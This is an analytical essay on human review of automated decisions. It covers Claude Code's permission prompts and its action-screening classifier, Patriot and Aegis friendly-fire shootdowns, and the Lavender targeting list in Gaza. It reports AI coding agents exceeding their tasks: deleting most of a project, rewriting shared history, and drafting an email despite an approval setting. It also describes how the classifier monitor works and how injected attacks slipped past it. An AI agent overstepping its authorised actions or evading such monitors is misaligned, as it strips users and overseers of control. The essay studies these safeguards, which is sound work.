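Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex.

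The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that Claude Code's users are careless. If 10 of every 10,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse those 10 and approve the other 9,990, an even higher approval rate of 99.9%.

As with any agreement rate, the catch rate can't be worked out from the 97% either. A user who approves 97% of the 10,000 commands refuses 300, which might include all 10 dangerous ones or none. Refusing a safe command can be reasonable, for instance if the developer would rather solve the problem another way.

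The comparison with plans is suggestive but has a similar weakness. In Claude Code, the button for refusing a plan reads "No, keep planning", and users click it when they want changes, which a first plan may need far more often than a single command does. The 39% shows that users push back in some situations, but not that they would notice a dangerous command.

The 97% also excludes commands that users let through without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that automatically allows some shell commands. About 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In addition, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, so users spent no time on routine approvals in those sessions.

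### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic also ran a test with seeded errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Anthropic then ran its automated classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action, on the same commands.

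The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

This is much stronger evidence than the approval rate because every seeded command had a known right answer, so Anthropic could count the misses. The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the classifier. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so having both review every command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% for the classifier alone to 89.6%.

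The testers actually reviewed at least some commands before approving them. They approved 86% of the dangerous commands, while ordinary users approve 97% of all commands. If the two groups behave alike, people are somewhat more likely to stop a command when it is dangerous.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation could explain the testers' decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start.

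The experiment has other limits. Anthropic makes the classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and knew less about what belonged in them. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. It is hard to say whether developers at work would do better or worse.

The results also include only catch rates, since Anthropic measured the classifier's false refusals separately. Anthropic did not publish review times, so it is unknown whether the 143 testers who stopped the command had looked at it for longer than the 910 who approved it.

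### Seconds per prompt

Two other experiments from 2026 did measure time. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four types of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Median time | Catch rate | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A short description** | 16.3 seconds | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| **The exact details of the action** | 23.4 seconds | 56.7% | 10.0% |
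| **Those details, the user's instructions and a full log** | 38.6 seconds | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| **The same facts, organised around the consequence** | 33.2 seconds | 75.8% | 14.2% |

In the first three rows, the catch rate rises with review time, but the time isn't necessarily the cause. Volunteers took longer because they had more to read. Two-thirds of the unsafe requests resembled the invoice case, in which the flaw is apparent only in light of earlier steps. The short description left out those steps, so spending another 22 seconds on it would not have revealed the flaw.

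Volunteers in the last row caught more unsafe requests than those who read the log, and took less time. With 20 people per prompt type, the higher catch rate could be due to chance. Even with the shortest prompt, volunteers caught unsafe requests at more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, so they had reason to be suspicious.

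In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group of 34 people answered a prompt for every action. They spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per prompt, and blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

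Another group of 44 people answered only 10 prompts, because a model had already approved 8 of the 11 required actions. Those 10 prompts included all 7 actions that went too far. This group spent 120 seconds, or 12 seconds per prompt, and blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far. Removing the eight routine prompts saved each person only about 22 seconds, so people had probably been clicking through them quickly anyway. There is no sign that removing them made people better at judging the rest. But a session of 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to matter, so the result is weak evidence about a developer who sees a hundred a day.

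People may have liked some of the extra actions, so these blocking rates don't exactly measure how often people caught them. In the group that answered every prompt, 30 of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to.

### Damage reports and developers' accounts

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Some describe real damage, such as a wiped drive, and others describe weaknesses that someone found. The researchers identified the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the command. (A few reports involved both.)

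More review time would not have directly helped either group. Users in the 80 cases had no prompt to review, and users in the 31 cases would have had to look beyond the prompt. One person turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

People post about disasters more readily than about uneventful sessions, so these reports can't show how much riskier it is to skip the prompts. The 80 cases are 28% of the total, which is close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts, although the two figures cover different products and periods.

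Developers give mixed accounts of how they handle permission prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a group of 16 people, of whom only three read prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

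Of the practitioners, 76.6% said they review requests to write, delete or gain more privileges more carefully. They may overstate their care, and even careful readers can miss a flaw that isn't in the prompt. But if they do review these requests more carefully, an average time per prompt would not show how long their longest reviews take.

Interviewees described time pressure even though the prompts had no deadline. One developer with three hours to deliver a piece of work said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast tool.

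Many developers also check the work later. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% said they manually review the agent's changes. A quick approval can be sensible if the developer will read the edited code afterwards and can undo the edits, but later review can't reverse a password leak or restore a deleted file that has no backup.

### Replacing routine prompts with a classifier

The argument for automated review is that most users already give up much of the protection that permission prompts could offer. A classifier checks the hundredth command as thoroughly as the first and takes none of the developer's time.

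Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions go to the classifier, which first makes a fast yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons through the same evidence more carefully before deciding. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions.

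When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

An early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

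Suppose a classifier catches 89% of dangerous commands and wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe ones. If 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, it will block about 9 of those and 40 safe ones. It will let through about one dangerous command, whereas reviewers like Anthropic's testers would let through eight or nine. Nearly one in five of the 49 blocked commands would be dangerous, compared with one in a thousand of all commands, so having a person review only the blocked ones should also reduce the prevalence effect.

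Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the classifier. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

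Attackers can still get dangerous actions past the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) describes another outside test, which used deliberately ambiguous requests and mainly found unsafe actions that the classifier let through.

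### Defaults in 2026

Anthropic made the classifier the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. According to its November documentation, terminal and VS Code sessions now start in this mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law.

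Codex has a similar reviewer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that in late May and early June it was off by default and users received prompts.

Zhong and colleagues compared how six products handle files by default. Their comparison predates the change to Claude Code. A sandbox (last column) limits which files a command can reach.

| Product | Changing a file in the project | Changing a file elsewhere | Sandbox for shell commands |
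|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code (Manual mode)** | Asks | Asks | Optional |
| **Codex** | Allows | Refuses | On |
| **Cursor** | Allows | Allows | On |
| **OpenCode** | Allows | Asks | None |
| **Gemini CLI** | Asks | Refuses | Optional |
| **VS Code Copilot** | Asks | Refuses | Optional |

The file rules cover only the agent's built-in editing tools. An agent can often make the same change with a shell command, which falls under separate rules. Codex and Cursor may also ask for approval to rerun a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside.

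### Whether automated review removes consent

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a model can't replace the user's judgment. Users' instructions are often vague and may omit things that matter, such as which files are irreplaceable, and a model can't infer information it doesn't have. An attacker who can deceive the agent may also be able to deceive the model that checks it. They add that none of the 21 products they surveyed in April 2026 relied on a model alone. Claude Code's new default has since weakened that point.

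The classifier's mistakes support the argument about missing information. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

But a user who approves everything by reflex doesn't supply the missing information either. Wang and colleagues accept that current prompts work badly, since a single task can produce dozens, and they want better ways for people to state what they intend. Claude Code's automatic mode still lets users do this to some extent. They can require a prompt for particular commands, or give an instruction such as "don't push", which the classifier treats as a reason to block. That instruction can disappear when the software condenses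 a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

The objection is most convincing when software acts without the approval a user has asked to give. Michael and Roesner set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval", and it still created an email draft without asking. The draft was harmless, but the user could prevent this behaviour only by blocking the tool. Prompts can also keep people informed even if they never refuse one. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about no longer being sure what the agent was doing after bypassing permissions.

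Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers depend on) themselves rather than rely on the classifier. Its engineers write that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". None of these experiments measured how much such a careful reviewer catches, so the advice is based more on judgment than on data.

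The earlier formula for the best review time supports treating the two kinds of command differently. With its illustrative values and a one-in-a-thousand chance that a command is wrong, a person shouldn't review the command at all if a mistake would cost €100. If a mistake would cost €100,000, the best review time is about five minutes, provided that the developer spends them checking the script and the affected systems, not just the prompt.

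## Missile defence, where the threat sets the time limit

Air-defence crews have to decide before the missile arrives, which may leave minutes or only seconds, whereas a coding agent's permission prompt can wait for hours. Military investigators have reconstructed several of these crews' mistakes in detail, so we can ask what the crews would have learned with another minute.

### How a Patriot battery engages a target

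Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with a small crew. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, sets out how an engagement works. (John Hawley is an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.)

1. The radar detects an object and follows it, creating a track.
2. The computer classifies the track from its flight path and other characteristics, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. It also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically.
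3. The crew add what they know from other sources and apply the rules of engagement.
4. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.
5. The operator can still abort the missile in flight.

Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a presentation for an MIT course, gives rough times for these steps. Detection takes about 20 seconds, the crew's checks take 10 to 60, and choosing a launcher and loading data into the missile takes another 20. One officer identifies the target and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires. The time available for the crew's checks is then:

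time available = F − d − u − m

The crew can review a launch only after they have detected the incoming missile and prepared the interceptor, and before the interceptor must leave to reach the missile in time. Bertuccelli puts the flight time of Iraq's Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes. If the interceptor must leave 60 seconds before impact (an assumption), and detection and preparation together take 40 seconds, the crew have between 80 and 140 seconds for review, enough for one or two careful checks.

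Switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode turns a consent rule into a veto rule. This matters most when several missiles arrive together, because a crew that needs a minute to check each of five missiles can't check them all in time. In semi-automatic mode the unchecked missiles get through, while in automatic mode the battery fires at every unchecked track, including any that is really a friendly aircraft.

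Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers that level of automation reasonable for defending against a nuclear attack, but not for Patriot, which works in crowded airspace where tracks are more ambiguous. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use the automatic mode, but that changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that official guidance had made it the default by 2002.

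### The British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As one began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The computer sent a friend-or-foe identification query and received no answer. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen aboard.

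The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), but the published summary doesn't give the time they used. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to the jet's destruction at three minutes, but that includes the interceptor's flight.

It is unclear whether the crew approved the shot or failed to veto it. The British summary describes the crew launching the missile. Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both of that year's Patriot shootdowns. Kahn and colleagues, however, write that in some of the incidents a person confirmed the engagement in semi-automatic mode.

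The British board of inquiry found several contributing factors, and only some of them had to do with time.

| Factor | What the board found | Would another minute have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| **Classification rules** | They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the known Iraqi threat, so a descending jet could match them | Probably, because the jet's path was about to change |
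| **The Tornado's IFF** | It had a fault, probably a power failure, that the airmen didn't know about | No, a second query would probably have gone unanswered too |
| **The battery's IFF codes** | It lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used | No, unless someone sent the codes |
| **Isolation** | Its communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so it reached headquarters by radio through another battery | Only if someone with a wider view had answered in time |
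| **Training** | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | Only if they had used it to question the classification |
| **Flight routes** | The procedures for returning aircraft didn't take account of where the Patriot batteries were | No |

The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This is unusually direct evidence that more time would have prevented a wrong approval. The new evidence would have appeared on the crew's screen, so they wouldn't have needed to search for it.

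But the crew couldn't know that waiting was safe. If the track had been a real missile, a long enough delay could have killed them. Tighter classification rules would have reduced the risk of a mistake without exposing the crew to the risk of waiting. The US investigation found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

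### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. A battery could then select a target but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, a battery reported an Iraqi missile near Karbala, in central Iraq. The track came from a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, but the command centre also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery detected the track and concluded that a missile was heading for its position. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. The centre ordered a launch, and the pilot was killed. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the military's findings.

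Hawley gives a different account of that order. The officer in charge at the centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher would fire once it was made ready. If Hawley is right, the second look failed because the officer gave his approval without realising it.

The agreement between the two batteries may also have been weak evidence of a real missile. Hawley attributes the missile track to radar interference. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, explains that nearby Patriot radars following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. Suppose a report from one battery multiplies the odds that a missile is real by ten. Two independent reports would multiply them by 100. If the same interference caused both reports, the second adds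 nothing and the odds are still multiplied by only ten.

Another minute spent comparing the two batteries' screens might therefore have made the operators more confident in their mistake. They needed independent evidence, such as a report from a radar aircraft or from a different type of radar on a ship or on the ground. Waiting would eventually have shown whether the missile was real, but too late to stop it if it was.

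An Army board concluded that the officer had enough information to abort the missile after launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Central Command, which ran the war, later decided against disciplinary action.

### Why the crews trusted the system

Real missiles were rare compared with friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 sorties, but those two made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US units.

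So a classification system could be right about almost every aircraft and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it proposed to fire. The 18% covers only the engagements that went ahead, so it doesn't show how often crews caught the system's mistakes.

Crews had little reason to expect such frequent errors. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that earlier tests had shown the system misclassifying tracks, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users.) Training relied on rote drills, and inexperienced people often held key positions. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

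Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre, described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." After hours of monitoring, an operator has to spend part of that minute working out what is happening in the surrounding airspace, which leaves less time to judge a track. A well-practised operator who has followed friendly flights starts with more of the evidence in mind.

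Pentagon policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley argues that in practice this has often meant little more than having someone at the controls. In his view, an automated system with an untrained crew is effectively fully automatic, which makes the crew's approval nominal.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that to work. If the approver can't answer in time, requiring permission has the same effect as refusing every request. The rule prevented further friendly-fire shootdowns, and Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles, but if it had, troops would have been left unprotected.

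The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement. According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), it replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby. Weapon Safe removes the ambiguity that contributed to the F/A-18's loss, but gives the operator no new information about the track. Crews also learned to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when crews faced situations they hadn't trained for.

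### The Vincennes and the Navy's policy

The US Navy's Aegis system can also fire automatically, though a person can stop it. Kahn and colleagues found that the Navy nevertheless preferred to leave decisions to people. Several qualified sailors help to identify each radar track, and they can do so manually even when the system could do it.

This didn't prevent the deadliest mistake of the group, on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of a possible attack.

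The crew had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. The Aegis system accurately tracked the aircraft as it climbed, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. *Machine Failing* traces this partly to the display, which showed altitude but not how it was changing, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis, had argued in vain for a rate-of-change indicator.

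Another explanation is that the computer gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received readings from the Navy aircraft, which really was descending.

Under the first explanation, an extra minute could have helped because the airliner would have climbed further, making its change in altitude easier to notice. Under the second, asking again about the old track number would only have produced more misleading readings. The correct altitude was already available in both cases, and a better display or a warning about the new track number would have made it quicker to find.

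The accident shows that giving people more control doesn't ensure they will understand the evidence. It doesn't show that the Army's policy was safer, since Patriot and Aegis crews worked in different conditions and there are too few accidents to compare. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warned crews that IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to get as many aircraft as possible to investigate an unknown contact. But if time was short and the right IFF reply didn't come, they had to assume the contact was an enemy. That rule would also have endangered a Tornado with a broken transponder.

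### The losses of 2024 and 2026

A similar incident occurred in the Red Sea on the night of 21 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier during an attack by Yemen's Houthi rebels. The first missile brought down one jet, whose two crew members ejected safely, and the second passed just behind the other.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship's IFF equipment and its data link with other forces had been failing for weeks. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared on the ship's system as "unknown". According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on duty didn't know that the IFF was down. They may therefore have mistaken the lack of a friendly reply for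 evidence that the jets weren't friendly.

The commanding officer decided to fire, and the investigation judged that decision wrong on the information available. Automation contributed by giving the crew unreliable information. Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF problem also affected other ships and that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Neither account describes the ship firing automatically.

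Another minute would probably have brought new evidence, but it would have helped only if that evidence had reached the commanding officer. At about the time of the first launch, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff saw friendly markings on a track that the group had taken for a cruise missile, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." But the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, and TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or didn't hear calls to stop. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake to insufficient joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that others on the ship didn't challenge the mistake firmly enough.

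The United States lost three F-15E jets over Kuwait in March 2026. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences during an Iranian attack. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites American news reports that a Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles, but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* notes that the US military hadn't publicly confirmed this. These accounts don't establish whether an automated system was involved or how long anyone had to decide.

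The same is true of an American F-16 whose pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The military's preliminary assessment is that another US aircraft was to blame, and the investigation is still open (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

### Deciding before the missile appears

One response to these deadlines is to make the important decisions earlier. A crew with a minute to act depends on choices made by people who had days or months to study the enemy's weapons, consult flight plans and test the software on friendly aircraft. The argument is that if the crew can't gather new evidence in that minute, the most meaningful human judgment has to come before it.

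Rules of engagement are the most familiar way to do this. Commanders can also set a weapon control status, which determines when crews may fire, and designate zones or routes where friendly aircraft should be safe. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors after the Patriot shootdowns. A senior British commander recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off. That check might have revealed the Tornado's IFF fault hours before a Patriot crew had to interpret the aircraft's failure to respond.

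Advance decisions also help a defence cope with many missiles at once. Despite his criticisms, Hawley accepts that large ballistic missile attacks require a high level of automation, because crews who insist on controlling each engagement could be overwhelmed. A commander could keep batteries in semi-automatic mode while many friendly aircraft are flying and switch to automatic during a heavy missile attack. The commander would really be approving the change of mode, even if nobody could review each launch.

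The obvious weakness of deciding in advance is that people can't see the case they are deciding. The broad rules that classified the Tornado as a missile were also set in advance, and the extra time their designers had didn't make the rules suitable for Iraq. The Tornado's crew followed the published procedure for returning to base. They didn't know their IFF had failed, so they had no reason to use the separate procedure for aircraft without a working one.

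Plans can also go out of date within hours. Before the Gettysburg shootdown, the air-defence plan wasn't fully approved and hadn't reached every unit. The Houthis then responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned jets from the strike mission to defend the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors. A safe corridor or a list of friendly flights would have protected the returning jets only if someone had kept it current and the cruiser had received it.

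This is a good reason to keep a person able to intervene, but it doesn't show that the person can intervene effectively. An isolated Patriot crew looking at a missile symbol may know little more about the particular aircraft than the people who wrote the classification rules. The operator's veto is most useful when she has evidence that those people lacked, such as a radio call from a pilot or a report from another radar.

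## Targeting cells, where the pace of strikes sets the time

A targeting cell is a group of intelligence analysts, weapons planners and lawyers who review and prepare strikes for a commander to approve. Unlike an air-defence crew, which must act before an incoming missile arrives, the attacker in most strikes on buildings decides how many targets to hit and when. The time available to review each target therefore depends largely on the attacker's own plan. If software starts nominating targets faster, the targeting cell has less time for each one unless it gets more staff or the commander accepts fewer strikes.

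### From nomination to strike

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how a target moves through the process.

1. Software sorts raw intelligence, such as phone data and drone video, and picks out people, vehicles or buildings of possible interest.
2. An analyst decides whether one of them is a target, ideally by checking the software's identification against other kinds of intelligence.
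3. Planners choose a weapon, a time and a place, and estimate how many civilians the strike might kill.
4. A lawyer may advise on whether the strike is legal, and a commander approves or refuses it.
5. After the strike, analysts assess the damage, which can reveal mistakes in the earlier steps.

RUSI argues that human involvement probably matters most in the second step. Planners who start from a wrong identification may carefully choose a suitable weapon to use against the wrong person.

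The checks also depend on whether armed forces selected the target in advance (a deliberate target, such as a naval base) or it appeared at short notice (a dynamic target, such as a moving vehicle). Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the US military keeps lists of deliberate targets for years and that reviewers normally look at them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, vetting the intelligence behind a target is optional under American doctrine.

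Cox, a former military lawyer, describes other exceptions in a comment on Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?*, a law blog article about Israeli targeting.

| Check | When it applies |
|---|---|
| **Deciding whether the target is military or civilian** | Always |
| **Vetting the underlying intelligence** | Optional under US doctrine |
| **Formal estimate of civilian casualties** | Deliberate targets; dynamic ones get a shorter version, and strikes to defend troops need none |
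| **Lawyer's review of the file** | Best practice when there are enough lawyers |
| **Second look 24 to 48 hours before the strike** | Normal practice for deliberate targets |

A commander in a hurry can therefore skip some of these checks without breaking a rule. The check that always applies, distinguishing military from civilian targets, depends on the accuracy of intelligence that may not have been vetted.

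### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define an appropriate level or set a review time. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this ambiguous phrase from the 2012 version.

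Under the directive, an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. An operator who can stop it has a veto. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, which amounts to a consent rule. Its software may still find possible targets, rank them and time the shot. A weapon might count as semi-autonomous even if its operator accepted every suggestion within a second, although the general requirement for appropriate human judgment would still apply.

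The directive covers only weapon systems, so a program that only compiles or ranks targets seems to fall outside it. It requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it doesn't require this for semi-autonomous ones. A missile that flies exactly where its operators sent it could therefore meet every requirement, even if the coordinates came from a list that nobody had checked properly.

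### Lavender and the 20-second check

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, describes a list of this kind. Its sources are six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and had first-hand experience of AI targeting. They said a system called Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from the data of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for people with similar traits. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target.

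In earlier wars, according to these officers, analysts went through a long process before the army could kill someone at home. They cross-checked evidence that the person was a senior militant, then found out where he lived and when he was there. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended such strikes to junior militants. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred of the system's selections and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence. One officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, for example by listening to a voice. The officers assumed that the militant groups had no women, so they treated a female voice as a sign of a system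 error. B. described having "zero added value as a human" in this step.

At 20 seconds each, the whole list would take:

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours

At 20 seconds per person, checking all 37,000 people on the list would take about 206 hours, which ten officers could finish in less than three eight-hour days. B. handled dozens of targets a day, and even 60 would have taken him only 20 minutes. The 20 seconds covers only one check, and an examination of likely civilian deaths was supposed to follow. The 206-hour total is for everyone on the list, because +972 Magazine doesn't report how many of them the army attacked.

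If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. But officers said the army sometimes lowered the threshold when it ran short of targets, which probably raised the error rate. The sample also measured affiliation with Hamas, and officers said the army defined affiliation more broadly at some times than at others. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers.

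### Which errors a check of sex can catch

Suppose a quarter of the 3,700 people wrongly marked were women. A perfect check of sex would catch those 925 women, or 25% of the errors, but none of the 2,775 men, even if reviewers spent twenty minutes checking the sex of each one.

| Source of the error | Could a check of sex catch it? | What else might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| **A militant's phone now belongs to his wife** | Yes | Finding out who uses the phone |
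| **A militant's phone now belongs to his son or brother** | No | Finding out who uses the phone |
| **A man has the same name and nickname as a militant** | No | Checking his address and family |
| **A policeman or civil defence worker communicates like a militant** | No | Checking where he works |
| **A militant is no longer in the house** | No | Checking his location just before the strike |

(The last column gives plausible checks, not ones that the officers described.)

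B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones passed to a son, an older brother or some other man. If so, the share of women is probably below a quarter, and the check missed the system's most common error.

More time would have helped if officers had used it to find out who was using a phone. Suppose investigating each person on the list for ten minutes could catch half of the 3,700 errors. This would take about 6,200 hours, or 100 officers for eight days. That is a large commitment in a war, but it would remove one wrongly marked person for every 3.3 hours of work.

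One officer defended the brief check by saying that a junior militant isn't worth an analyst's time. But a target's low rank reduces only what the army gains by killing him, not the harm if he turns out to be a civilian. Two officers said that the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target in the first weeks. Because killing a junior militant achieves less, the army loses less by refusing a doubtful strike, which is a reason to check more carefully or attack fewer people.

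B.'s other defence was that soldiers who had just lost friends might judge worse than a statistical system. That could be true, and it would be a reason to give the machine a say in the decision, but it doesn't explain why the human check should look for only one kind of error.

### The Israeli military's denial

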